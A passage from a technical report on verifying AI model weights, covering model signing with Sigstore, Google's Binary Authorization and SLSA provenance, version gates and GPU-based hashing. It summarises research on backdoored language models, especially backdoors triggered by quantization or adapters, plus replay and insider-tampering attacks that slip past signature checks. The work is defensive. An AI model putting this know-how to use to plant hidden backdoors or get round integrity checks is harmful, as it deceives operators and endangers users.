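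Hashing takes most of the time. By default the library computes one SHA-256 digest per file. It can also cut each file into 1 GB shards and hash them in parallel, which Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* recommends for large files. Sharding makes the manifest only slightly longer, since a two-terabyte model has about 2,000 shards and their digests take up 64 kilobytes. BLAKE3 needs no shards because it already splits its input internally.

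In 2024 Sigstore reported that it had verified Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, in 1.8 seconds. At that rate, checking two terabytes would take a little over four minutes. That speed requires a disk that can deliver nearly 8 GB a second. A server with slower storage spends most of the time waiting for data.

### Signing and verifying with each kind of key

Every signing method starts by hashing the files, writing the manifest, signing it and saving the bundle. The verifier first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

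The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model_signing* notes that hashing and signing have default settings but verification has no sensible default. An attacker who can replace the model can also replace the bundle, including any key or certificate in it, so the verifier has to get the expected signer's identity from a source the attacker doesn't control.

With bare keys, the signer gives its public key directly to everyone who needs to verify its signatures. This suits a company that signs models for its own servers, since it can install the public key during server setup. The key has no name or expiry date attached. If the private key leaks, the company has to replace the public key on every server.

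**Enterprise certificates.** The company's certificate authority issues a certificate containing the signer's public key. The verifier holds only the authority's root certificate. It checks the chain from the root to the signer's certificate, then uses the key in that certificate to check the manifest's signature. The company can change signing keys without updating its servers, because every new certificate chains to the same root. OMS also accepts a self-signed certificate, which the verifier has to trust in advance, as it would a bare key, because no authority has signed it.

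With either method, the private key can stay in a hardware security device, which the library reaches through the standard PKCS #11 interface. An attacker cannot copy the key out of the device, but one who has broken into the signing machine can still use the device to sign a tampered model.

**Keyless signing.** Sigstore's default method does use a key, but only for one signing, so nobody has to store or protect it:

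1. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the provider issues a short-lived token that confirms the login. An automated job can use the identity that its platform assigns to it.
2. The tool creates a new key pair and presents the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the public key to the login identity and expires soon afterwards.
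3. The tool signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes or changes old ones.
4. The tool saves the certificate, the log's timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry in the bundle.

The verifier specifies the identity it expects and the provider that should have confirmed it, because another provider might issue a token with the same email address. Before comparing the files, the verifier checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to that identity, that the signature matches the certificate's key and that the log contains the entry. The log records the time of signing, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

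For a job on GitHub Actions, the signing identity includes the repository, workflow file and branch. An operator can therefore require a model signed by the developer's release pipeline and reject one that an employee signed from a laptop.

### What the public log shows

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so the proof in the bundle needs only 30 digests even for a log with a billion entries. Anyone who saved an earlier root can also check that the current log still contains every earlier entry, which makes it hard for the log's operator to remove one without being noticed.

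The log mainly benefits the signer. Suppose a thief takes over a release engineer's account and signs a tampered copy of the model. Verifiers accept that copy only if its signature is in the log, so the thief has to add an entry under the developer's identity. The developer can then spot the unauthorized signing by comparing the log with its own list of releases. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the same reason for the log, using the example of a rogue insider. By contrast, a thief who steals a bare key can sign on a private computer and leave no record.

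This protection works after the fact, and only if somebody checks the log. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, but its monitoring tool was still under development when it released version 1.1.1. In the Saturday example, anyone who downloaded the tampered model on Sunday received a copy that passed every check.

The log can help expose "split-view attacks", in which different users receive different models, but Google overstates its protection by claiming that it rules them out. A dishonest developer could sign one model for the public and another for a single target, log both, and have both verify. The second signing would leave public evidence that a careful target or journalist could find.

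Public logging also reveals who signs and when, which a company may prefer to hide before a release. The library can use a private Sigstore instance instead, but then only the company's own staff can monitor the log.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a folder with four files: two weight files, a tokenizer and a chat template. Its release pipeline signs the folder keylessly, producing a manifest with four entries, one per file. A customer then verifies a downloaded copy, naming the pipeline as the expected signer. The result depends on what an attacker does to the copy before the customer verifies it.

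| Attacker's action | Signature and identity | Comparison of files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte in the second weight file | Pass | Fails: one digest differs | Rejected |
| Adds a fifth file | Pass | Fails: the manifest has no such file | Rejected |
| Changes a weight file and corrects its digest in the manifest | Signature fails | Not reached | Rejected |
| Changes a weight file and signs a new manifest from a personal account | Identity fails | Not reached | Rejected |
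| Changes the chat template, which is on the ignore list | Pass | Passes: the verifier skips this file | Accepted |
| Puts back last year's release with its original signature | Pass | Passes | Accepted |

An added file can do harm even if the attacker doesn't change the other four, because some loading programs run scripts they find in a model's folder.

When the check fails, the error message may not explain why. Red Hat signed a copy of Granite 3.2 2B, an IBM model, deleted its configuration file and verified it again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and the missing file had caused the failure. To find which file changed, an investigator has to compare the signed list of files with the current one.

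If an attacker signs from a personal account, the digests in the bundle still match the files, the certificate is genuine and the log contains the entry. Only checking the signer against the expected identity stops this attack.

The ignore list is for files in the folder that have no effect on the model. By default, the library skips only files belonging to Git, the version-control system. Users can add others, and Sigstore's own example adds the README. Adding a chat template would be a serious mistake, since an attacker could then insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights, so operators should choose the list as carefully as they choose the expected signer.

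### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025, and claims that this made NGC the first major hub with signed models. Signed models have a badge in the catalog, and customers can verify them with OpenSSF's tool and NVIDIA's public certificate.

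NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, after training, optimization and packaging, so its signature does not rule out an insider's edit during those steps. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. The catalog also includes models that NVIDIA did not train, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but a customer needs evidence from Meta to confirm that it matches the original.

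NVIDIA's instructions also tell customers to download the certificate from NGC's server, so an attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier or obtained it elsewhere would notice the change.

NIM, NVIDIA's line of ready-made containers for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but customers must check signatures manually. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the steps. The customer looks up which model version the container uses, downloads a copy of it and its signature to a local folder, and runs the verification tool on that copy. The result applies only to that copy, so to extend it to the container's own files, the customer has to serve the verified copy or compare the two.

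IBM signs its Granite models keylessly, with an IBM email address as the signer's identity and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses. Before verifying a model, users must make sure that Git has fetched the actual weight files and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder. A partial download fails verification just as tampering would.

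The big public hubs lag behind in adopting model signing. When the library came out, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. HiddenLayer later reported that Google, which owns Kaggle, was prototyping model signing, but there is no clear public confirmation that Kaggle adopted it or that Hugging Face checks these signatures on upload. A signature is an ordinary file, so a publisher can still put one in a model's folder on either hub and leave the checking to whoever downloads it.

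There is even less public evidence about whether the large closed developers use OMS. An Anthropic employee co-chairs the Coalition for Secure AI's technical steering committee, and Google leads much of the work on OMS, but this doesn't show that either company uses OMS to sign the weights it serves customers with. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't appear to have said publicly whether they do. Outsiders couldn't check such signatures because they never receive the files.

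### What a valid signature leaves open

OMS does not enforce verification. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave this to the user, and describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. When an administrator labels a pod (a group of containers that run together), the add-on inserts a small program that verifies the model first. If verification fails, the pod does not start.

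Sigstore describes this add-on as an alpha version. It checks only labelled pods, so anyone who can start a pod without the label avoids the check. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The program also finishes its check before the main container opens the files, so anyone who can write to the storage can still change them in between.

Attackers can gain control of signing keys and accounts. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers distributed malicious software under a genuine signature, as the reason to prefer certificates that expire quickly. Keyless signing removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the signer's login account can still sign. Attackers can also target the verifying tool, so NVIDIA advises customers to check the digest of the signing package before installing it, in case someone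 has published a fake under a similar name.

Replay is the weakness that receives the least attention. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, learns in May that users can easily bypass its safety training, and publishes a corrected version in June. An attacker with write access to a customer's storage then restores the March files and their signature. The developer did sign those files, so the signature and identity checks pass and every digest matches. The log still contains the March entry because it keeps entries permanently by design. It doesn't matter that the March certificate has expired, because the timestamp shows that the developer signed the files while it was valid.

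Signing does not stop a compromised hub from serving everyone an older signed version of a model, or a different model by the same signer, although the Coalition for Secure AI writes that it completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. Both substitutes would pass verification, because the library's verify command takes a folder, a signature and an expected key or identity, but no model name or version. All of NVIDIA's models, for example, verify against the same certificate. A customer would probably notice a model of the wrong size, but an older version of the right model could run unnoticed for months.

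Maruseac and colleagues want to add the model's version, among other details, to the format. A signed version number would help only if the verifier also knew from another source which version is current. Withdrawing the signing key would also invalidate every good model signed with it. The more direct remedy is a deployment gate that approves one exact digest for production and rejects everything else.

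The Coalition for Secure AI also states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The format allows for signed claims about a model, such as a benchmark score or a record of how the developer made it, but a valid signature doesn't make them true. The coalition argues that a consumer who discovers a false claim can stop trusting the signer. This deters companies with a reputation to protect more than it deters anonymous accounts on a public hub.

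The library checks files on a disk. Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore covers stored model files but not training data or model outputs. An operator that quantizes the model after download has to sign the converted files itself. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying immediately after download and, ideally, again just before the model loads into memory. Even then, the server reads the files once to verify them and again to load them, and an attacker who controls the disk can return different bytes the second time. Modelwrap, from the hosting company Tinfoil, closes this gap by checking the data at every disk read.

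## Approving a model for production: Google's Binary Authorization and signed provenance

A signature protects a fleet only if servers reject anything unsigned. Google enforced such a rule for ordinary software long before it began signing models. Borg, the system that schedules jobs across Google's data centers, starts a job only after a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) confirms where the job's code came from. Google (2019) announced a paper on BAB in December, and Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes it in more detail.

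### How Google decides what may run

BAB guards against insider risk, which covers both a malicious employee and an outsider using an employee's stolen account. Code normally reaches production in four steps:

1. An engineer other than the author reviews and approves the change.
2. An isolated build system compiles the code and signs its provenance, a record of the sources, dependencies and settings that went into the program, along with the program's digest.
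3. Someone asks Borg to start the program as a job. Borg's central controller uses BAB to compare the job with the policy of the service it would run as.
4. If the job complies, the controller issues it a cryptographic certificate and starts it. The job needs this certificate to prove its identity to other services, including those that hold user data.

The check applies even to people who have permission to deploy the service. By default, the policy requires that code be traceable to readable sources, come from Google's main repository, and run with reviewed settings. The policy is itself code, so changing it also requires a second person.

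Google Cloud sells a version of the system to customers. Each stage of a customer's release process signs an attestation (a signed claim about a program), and the cluster verifies those signatures with public keys before it starts a container. One example policy from Google Cloud requires a central build, a vulnerability scan and approval by test engineers. An attacker who takes over the scanner still has to get past the other two requirements. Google's own clusters launch more than four billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second, so people can approve policies and releases but not individual launches.

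On Kubernetes, this check usually runs in an admission controller, a component that receives every request to start a container and can reject it. The controller reads the container's digest, fetches the attestations for that digest and tests each signature. The request should name the container by digest, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to different files. A cluster-wide admission check covers everything the administrator has not exempted, whereas users can avoid Sigstore's add-on for verifying models by leaving off a label.

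BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day, since a policy may have changed after a job started. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to fix it themselves.

### Extending the check to weights

An admission check designed for containers can fail to cover the weights. A two-terabyte model usually sits in separate storage, and the serving program loads it at startup. If the job's settings tell the program to load whatever is in a folder called "production", an insider can replace the files in that folder without changing the container, the settings or any signature, and the job still passes the check. The operator can prevent this by putting the digest of the model's manifest in the reviewed settings and having the serving program reject files that don't match. Changing the model then requires changing the settings, which a second person must approve.

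*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's plans for protecting its own models, including against an insider who overwrites selected weights. Google already recorded a unique version identifier and a SHA-256 digest for every model in its internal catalog. At the time of the paper, it was adopting signed provenance that ties each model to the service account that trained it (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person). It aimed to verify all its models against the expected signing keys, so that no insider could change the weights undetected.

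This was a plan in progress, and Google doesn't appear to have announced its completion. Google's later public work mostly concerns models that people share. One example is an experiment, described by OpenSSF, that tied each signed model on Kaggle to its author's identity.

BAB's treatment of machine learning also has a gap. Google Cloud writes that iterative development of machine-learning code does not lend itself to human review before deployment, and that "alternative controls" compensate, but it does not say what they are. Jobs with no access to sensitive data also run under looser rules. Both exceptions make sense for research, but research jobs produce the checkpoints that later go into production. An operator copying Google's approach would need a strict boundary between research and production that lets a checkpoint through only with evidence of its origin.

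### SLSA's build levels

In 2021 Google turned BAB into a public framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and later gave it to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* grades how far anyone can trust a provenance record. Level 0 has no requirements, and the others build on one another:

| Build level | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
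| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

For a model, the build is the training run. If the training platform signs a checkpoint's digest as soon as the run finishes, level 2 exposes any later edit an insider makes to the file. It gives much less protection against an insider who can add a step to the training job, because that step might alter the weights before the platform signs them, or steal the signing key.

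Level 3 is hard to reach for training because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, training runs are long, expensive and hard to isolate, and many training libraries let developers feed new data or code into a running job. Google was exploring whether it could reconstruct part of the record from its data-access logs. Quantization and file splitting are much easier to isolate because they are short jobs with a fixed input and a known program. An operator could reasonably require level 3 for those conversions years before it can for training.

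SLSA also defines a verification summary, a signed statement that a verifier has checked an artifact against a policy. A cluster can then check one signature at launch instead of examining a model's whole history, but it has to trust the verifier that wrote the summary.

### One promotion, from checkpoint to regional copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. For serving, it quantizes the weights to four bits, which shrinks them from two terabytes to about 500 gigabytes, and splits them into eight shards, one for each accelerator in a server. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a quantized model as a new artifact that needs its own provenance. By the same reasoning, the shards need their own provenance too.

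In the table, c, q and s are the manifest digests of the checkpoint, the quantized files and the shards.

| Step | Input | Output | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Code and data | Checkpoint c | Training platform |
| Research evaluation | c | Test results for c | Evaluation service |
| Quantization | c | Quantized files q | Conversion service |
| Splitting | q | Shards s | Conversion service |
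| Release evaluation | s | Test results for s | Evaluation service |
| Release | s and its record | Approval of s as version 13 | Two people |
| Copying to regions | s | s, unchanged | Nobody |

The deployment gate starts from s, the digest in the job's settings, and works backward. It looks for three signed statements showing that s came from q, q came from c, and c came from an approved training job. The input digest in each of the first two statements must equal the output digest in the next. The gate also requires passing test results for s and approval from two people. Copying doesn't change the bytes, so each region only compares its copy's digest with s.

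Suppose an insider edits the checkpoint in storage after the research evaluation, turning c into c′. The conversion service correctly records c′ as its input, but no statement from the training platform lists c′ as an output. The gate therefore can't trace the model back to the training platform and rejects it. A signature made at publication would not reveal the edit, because it would be computed over weights that had already been changed.

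An insider who controls the conversion service can do more, because they can make it issue a false record that tampered files came from c. If the conversion only split the weights into shards, any machine can check it by joining the shards, recomputing the digest and comparing it with q. Quantization can't be reversed because it discards information, so the operator needs a second, separately controlled service to repeat the conversion, with any sample data or random numbers fixed in advance and recorded. The training, conversion and evaluation services also need separate accounts and keys, or someone with one stolen credential could sign the entire chain.

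Two people need to approve the release, any change to the conversion and evaluation programs, and any change to the gate's policy, including its list of trusted keys. The policy is the easiest of these to neglect, but an insider who can add a key to the list can sign a false history for any model.

Two-person approval gives weaker protection for weights than for code. A reviewer can read a code change, but nobody can find seven wrong neurons by reading a trillion weights. The second approver can only confirm that the record is complete and the test results are acceptable. Two-person approval therefore stops one person from promoting an unapproved model, but it doesn't stop a model with a backdoor that the tests missed.

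The test results need protection as well, because an insider could otherwise leave the weights alone and change a failing score to a passing one. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people ran post-training evaluations without security guarantees and trusted the evaluator. They were considering running the tests inside a TEE and signing the scores.

### Why the tested files must be the served files

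The release evaluation is needed because someone can prepare a checkpoint so that its behavior changes when the operator quantizes it. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that the loss of precision is not significant enough to make a model mispredict. This is a fair description of most models that no one has tampered with, though heavy compression does reduce quality.

Researchers first demonstrated this on small image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), backdoored models labelled 9% to 29% of triggered images as the attacker wanted at full precision, and 96% to 100% after quantization to four bits. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed the same kind of change in language models, and *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. The table shows what a tester would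 have seen before and after quantization.

| Study | Model | Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder-3b | Code without detected flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0% | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Code without detected flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
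| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Successful jailbreaks | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |

At full precision, the altered model looked at least as safe as the original in three of the four rows, and the difference in the other was negligible. A company choosing between the two on security scores could well have picked the altered one.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the alteration after quantization either. On HumanEval, a coding test, the original StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of the problems and the altered, quantized version solved 19.8%. The release evaluation therefore has to repeat the safety and security tests on the converted files, as well as the capability tests.

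Tests at full precision cannot establish how a quantized model will behave, because rounding turns many slightly different checkpoints into the same quantized file, and those checkpoints need not behave alike. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models with identical quantized versions can give different answers at full precision. A tester can therefore examine a well-behaved checkpoint whose quantized version nobody would have approved.

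Provenance alone cannot catch this. In the worked example, c would be the file the training platform signed, the conversion service would convert it without tampering, and a second service would reproduce the quantized bytes exactly. Every link in the chain would be valid. Only the release evaluation of s would give an unusual result.

The test also has to use the conversion method that the operator will deploy. Dardini and colleagues studied models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. They measured no swaps of friend and foe by the altered models at full precision, but after quantization the rate reached 85.02%. How well the behavior survived a change of method depended on the method and the model, not on the number of bits alone, so a model that passes under one four-bit conversion may still fail under another. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the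 swap easier to train than with real traffic.

Egashira and colleagues found similarly uneven results in 2025 when they tried their GGUF technique on two other quantization methods. With a small Qwen model, the share of code without detected flaws fell from 88.4% to 13.0% under one method and from 96.0% to 42.6% under the other, but the planted advertising appeared in only about 1% of answers under either.

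Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the effect. In the 2024 experiments, noise raised the share of the quantized Phi-2 model's code with no detected flaws from 18.5% to 97.5% and left its benchmark scores intact. Ten times as much noise cut its HumanEval score to 13.8%. The right amount differs between models, and in the 2025 paper a level that worked for Qwen2.5-3B damaged Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who uses noise also has to record the random seed so that a second service can repeat the conversion. The operator should pick the seed only after the checkpoint is final, so that nobody can tailor the checkpoint to it.

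Testing the served files works well against these backdoors because quantization is their only trigger, so the bad behavior shows up in ordinary use of the quantized model. On 20 of the coding prompts, a tester would expect about 17 answers without detected flaws from the full-precision StarCoder-3b, and probably one or none from the quantized version. An attacker could also require a secret trigger in the input, as the 2021 image experiments did, and the tester would again have to search for it. The language-model experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters. The 2024 paper left out models of around 70 billion because of the computing power they required, so its results do not show how well the technique works at the scale of the largest commercial models.

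### Changes made after approval

Customers often adapt a model after the developer has released it, which can also change how it behaves. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers. In visual prompt learning, a user adapts a model to a new task by training a border of pixels that goes around every image, leaving the model's weights unchanged. BadBone's backdoor works only when an image has both a learned border and a trigger, here a small white square in the corner.

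With a learned border on ResNet50, an image classifier, the backdoored model labelled 98.66% of triggered images as automobiles, against 12.44% for a clean model. On triggered images from the model's original task, without a learned border, the backdoored model chose the attacker's label 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean model. This is the rate expected by chance, since the original task has 1,000 categories. A platform could therefore test the base model with the correct trigger and still miss the backdoor.

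Yang and colleagues report that six existing defenses were largely ineffective. One visible sign of the backdoor was a drop in ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a buyer could notice by comparing the model with the clean version. A buyer who gets the model only from the attacker can't make that comparison, and the file will match the attacker's own signed digest. The experiments show that a backdoor can stay inactive until a model is customized, but they cover only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well this would work in a large language model.

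For language models, the more common customization is an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the serving program applies to a base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter, changes neither the base model nor the quantization method, and doesn't know which quantization settings the victim will use. A gate that checks only the base model would admit this deployment, since every file it checks is genuine.

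The operator therefore has to approve the base model, adapter, learned prompt and chat template as one combination, with a digest for each component, and test them together. A cloud platform with thousands of customer adapters can't have two people study each one, but it can run automated tests on every combination and keep each customer's adapter away from everyone else's traffic.

### Old versions and emergency rollbacks

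Provenance and test results do not stop replay of a withdrawn model. A gate that approves exactly one digest would reject the withdrawn model, but most fleets need several approved digests because they serve more than one model and roll out new versions gradually. A minimum-version rule excludes old versions from the approved set.

Suppose the March release is version 12 and the corrected June release is version 13. The signed approval for each release includes its version number, the model's name and the digest, so an attacker cannot edit the number. Once version 13 is running everywhere, two people raise the minimum version for that model to 13. If an attacker then restores the March files with their genuine signatures, the gate rejects them because 12 is below 13. Without the name in the approval, version 40 of a small, weak model would pass as an upgrade.

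The minimum protects a region only if the region has the current value. An attacker could block updates to a region so that it keeps accepting version 12. To guard against this, the operator can sign the policy with an expiry time, say 24 hours, after which the region must fetch a new copy before it starts any more servers. An attacker who blocks updates, or a network fault, could then prevent the region from starting servers. A shorter expiry time reduces how long an old policy can be replayed but makes such outages more likely.

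Servers that loaded version 12 in March keep running it because the gate acts only when a job starts. A daily check like BAB's would find them, but the operator would still have to restart them with the new model.

A minimum-version rule also gets in the way of rollbacks. If version 13 starts producing garbage, engineers want the previous model back within minutes, but the gate will block it. For routine upgrades, the operator can leave the minimum alone until the new version has run for a week or two, and raise it immediately only when the old model is unsafe. If the unsafe model is still better than an outage, two people can approve the March digest again as version 14. The files have not changed, so nobody has to repeat the conversion or the tests.

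BAB has a broader emergency override, which lets a Google developer run unreviewed code during an outage. The developer has to give a reason. BAB logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Google needs the override because fixing an outage can require new code, and because BAB itself might fail and block every deployment.

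Emergencies involving weights rarely need that much freedom, because the usual fix is to return to an earlier model. An operator could therefore let a single engineer skip the second approval in an emergency, but only for a digest that had already passed the full process. Someone who stole that engineer's account could still do harm by restoring an old model, but could not introduce a tampered one.

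The main drawback of this approach is the time spent on evaluation. An operator that serves a model at two precisions on three kinds of accelerator may have six sets of files to approve, and running a full safety evaluation on each could delay a release by days. A faster plan is to run the full evaluation on one set and a shorter comparison on the other five. The comparison should catch large shifts like those in the quantization studies but could miss small ones.

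Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Google's model-signing library can sign every checkpoint during training but doesn't by default, because checkpoints are huge and signing can delay the run. They still recommend signing every checkpoint for long jobs on shared machines, where an attacker could corrupt a checkpoint and wait for the job to restart from it. For ordinary software, Google had its build service sign everything automatically, so most engineers did not have to change how they worked.

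### What developers say about approving weight changes

Google's 2024 paper is unusually specific about tampering, while other public commitments from frontier developers mostly concern theft. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It also mentioned stricter change management but did not say whether this covers promoting a new checkpoint. Anthropic said the security measures were meant to make the weights harder to steal.

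OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both ask for stronger security as models become more capable, and also focus on keeping the weights from getting out. Google DeepMind refers to the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Each level is defined by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. The report's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programs against insider threats.

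Some of these controls also help against tampering. Fewer copies and fewer people with access mean fewer chances to alter a model, provided that the limits cover writing as well as reading. Anthropic's limits on outgoing network traffic do nothing for integrity. They slow down the theft of two terabytes of weights, but an edit to seven neurons is well under a megabyte and is sent in, not out. Two-person approval for reading weights does not stop a single administrator from overwriting them, unless the rule also covers every change to the weights and to the gate's policy.

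## Hashing weights as they load: Intel's GPU-based check

An approved digest protects a server only if something on the server compares the loaded weights with it. Common open-source tools mostly skip that comparison. Many operators download models with Hugging Face's huggingface_hub library. *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a release before version 1.0, shows that the ordinary download path checks only that the finished file has the expected size. If it doesn't, the library reports an error and recommends downloading the file again.

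The size check catches incomplete downloads. In *OSError*, a post on Hugging Face's page for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the user superbigtree reported a weight file that stopped at 1.3 GB out of 4.8 GB, apparently because the disk was full. But a file with a Lazarus edit to seven neurons would pass because the edit doesn't change the file's size.

The library names each large file in its local cache after the file's SHA-256 digest, so the information for a better check is already available. But later starts reuse the cached file without downloading it again, so someone who edits the file and keeps its name can change what the server loads.

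Operators can run a separate command, `hf cache verify`, to compare local files with the checksums on the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, it lists any files that differ and exits with an error status, so a startup script can refuse to continue. By default it only warns about missing or extra files. Operators should turn those warnings into errors, since an added file can do harm, and name an exact revision, since the main branch can change. Because the checksums come from the Hub, the command can't detect an intruder who replaced both the model and its checksums there.

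### What safetensors and vLLM check

Many publishers store weights as safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace files that can run code when opened. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The loader rejects a file if its tensors overlap, leave gaps or don't match the length of the data. The format protects against hostile code and truncated files, but it has no checksum for the numbers. If someone overwrites a weight with another number of the same type, the file is still valid.

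These limits also apply to serving engines. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists vLLM, a popular open-source engine for serving language models, among the programs that depend on its download library. By default, vLLM does not appear to check weights against a digest when it loads them. It has an optional hash check for Tensorizer, a less common format, but the hashes are in the same file as the weights, so an attacker who can edit the file can change both.

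### The case for hashing on the GPU

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, published in October 2025, Marcin Spoczynski and Marcela Melara of Intel Labs propose moving the check to the GPU. They estimate that a CPU takes several minutes to compute the SHA-256 digest of a 100 GB model. Operators may avoid repeating slow checks by reusing a saved "verified" result, but that result is out of date as soon as someone changes the model.

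Checking on the CPU also leaves a check-to-use gap while the weights cross PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPUs.

In Intel's design, several GPUs build a Merkle tree together. Each GPU hashes its own shard of the model, then the GPUs exchange digests directly and combine them into a root, which the loader compares with the expected value.

If fine-tuning changes only one of four shards, the developer can rehash that shard, recompute the digests above it in the tree, and reuse the other digests. This takes about a quarter of the original work. Spoczynski and Melara apply the same idea to layers. In their example, two of six layers change and the other four keep their cached digests.

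The shortcut works for a developer signing a fine-tuned model, who knows which layers the training job changed. A server loading files from storage it doesn't trust has to hash all of them, because an attacker could have changed any shard and the server can't tell which without hashing them.

### What the published code leaves open

Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing on the GPU eliminates the check-to-use gap, but their sample PyTorch loader leaves the gap open. It reads the model file into host memory and hashes that data on the GPU, then calls PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which reads the file from disk again.

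The sample loader also marks a model as verified as soon as it has computed a digest, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. Without keys, it would accept any file it could read and hash. The listing shows only the main functions, so the full program may do more.

The gap also returns when a model is too big for the GPU's memory. For that case, the paper describes loading one chunk, hashing it, freeing the memory and moving on to the next. The serving program then has to load every chunk again before it can use the model.

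Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry avoids the second read by hashing the weights in GPU memory. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across that memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried several ways to collect and hash them. The fastest in most tests leaves the layers in place and uses a lookup table to assign each GPU thread a block of up to 8,192 bytes. For the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL, this method needs only 54 MB of extra memory. Copying the layers into one contiguous area before hashing needs another 8.6 GB, which a GPU nearly full of weights doesn't have.

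A digest computed this way will not match the file digests in an ordinary OMS manifest, because it covers the tensors in memory but not the file headers. The operator therefore needs a second set of reference digests, computed on a trusted machine that loads the approved files in the same way. A serving engine may merge or rearrange tensors as it loads them, so an engine update or a different number of GPUs could change the digests even when the model is the same. The type of GPU matters less, as Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four NVIDIA GPU models.

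Hashing in GPU memory does not help if the attacker controls the host, because a program on the CPU starts the hash and reads the result. Spoczynski and Melara address this with Intel TDX, a type of TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. An extension called TDX Connect is meant to bring GPUs into the protected area.

The paper's comparison of current and future capabilities lists GPU hashing and PyTorch integration as available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as available only with TDX Connect. This makes its claim to demonstrate practical deployment with TDX hard to accept. The paper also promises a mechanism that works across GPU vendors, but lists support for NVIDIA and AMD hardware as future work.

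### The missing measurements

The paper's "Performance Results" section is empty. Spoczynski and Melara write that the framework handles models from 1 GB to more than 100 GB and cuts the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They don't report which GPU they used, which models they timed or how fast the hashing ran.

Their most specific claim is a latency of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which means hashing more than 1 TB per second. This might be possible for data already in GPU memory, since they cite GPUs that can read it at up to 3 TB per second. But the weights have to reach the GPU first, and at the 32 GB per second they give for PCIe 5.0, moving one gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds. A full 16-lane PCIe 5.0 slot is about twice as fast and still takes 16 milliseconds. Even eight GPUs loading over eight such slots at once would average about 2 milliseconds per gigabyte.

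Gan and Ghodsi did measure their system, and found that hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-256 was up to 52.4 times as fast on an NVIDIA A100 as on a CPU. If the CPU hashed 2 GB per second, a reasonable speed for one modern core, the GPU hashed about 105 GB per second, or one gigabyte in about 10 milliseconds, which is a tenth of the speed Spoczynski and Melara claim.

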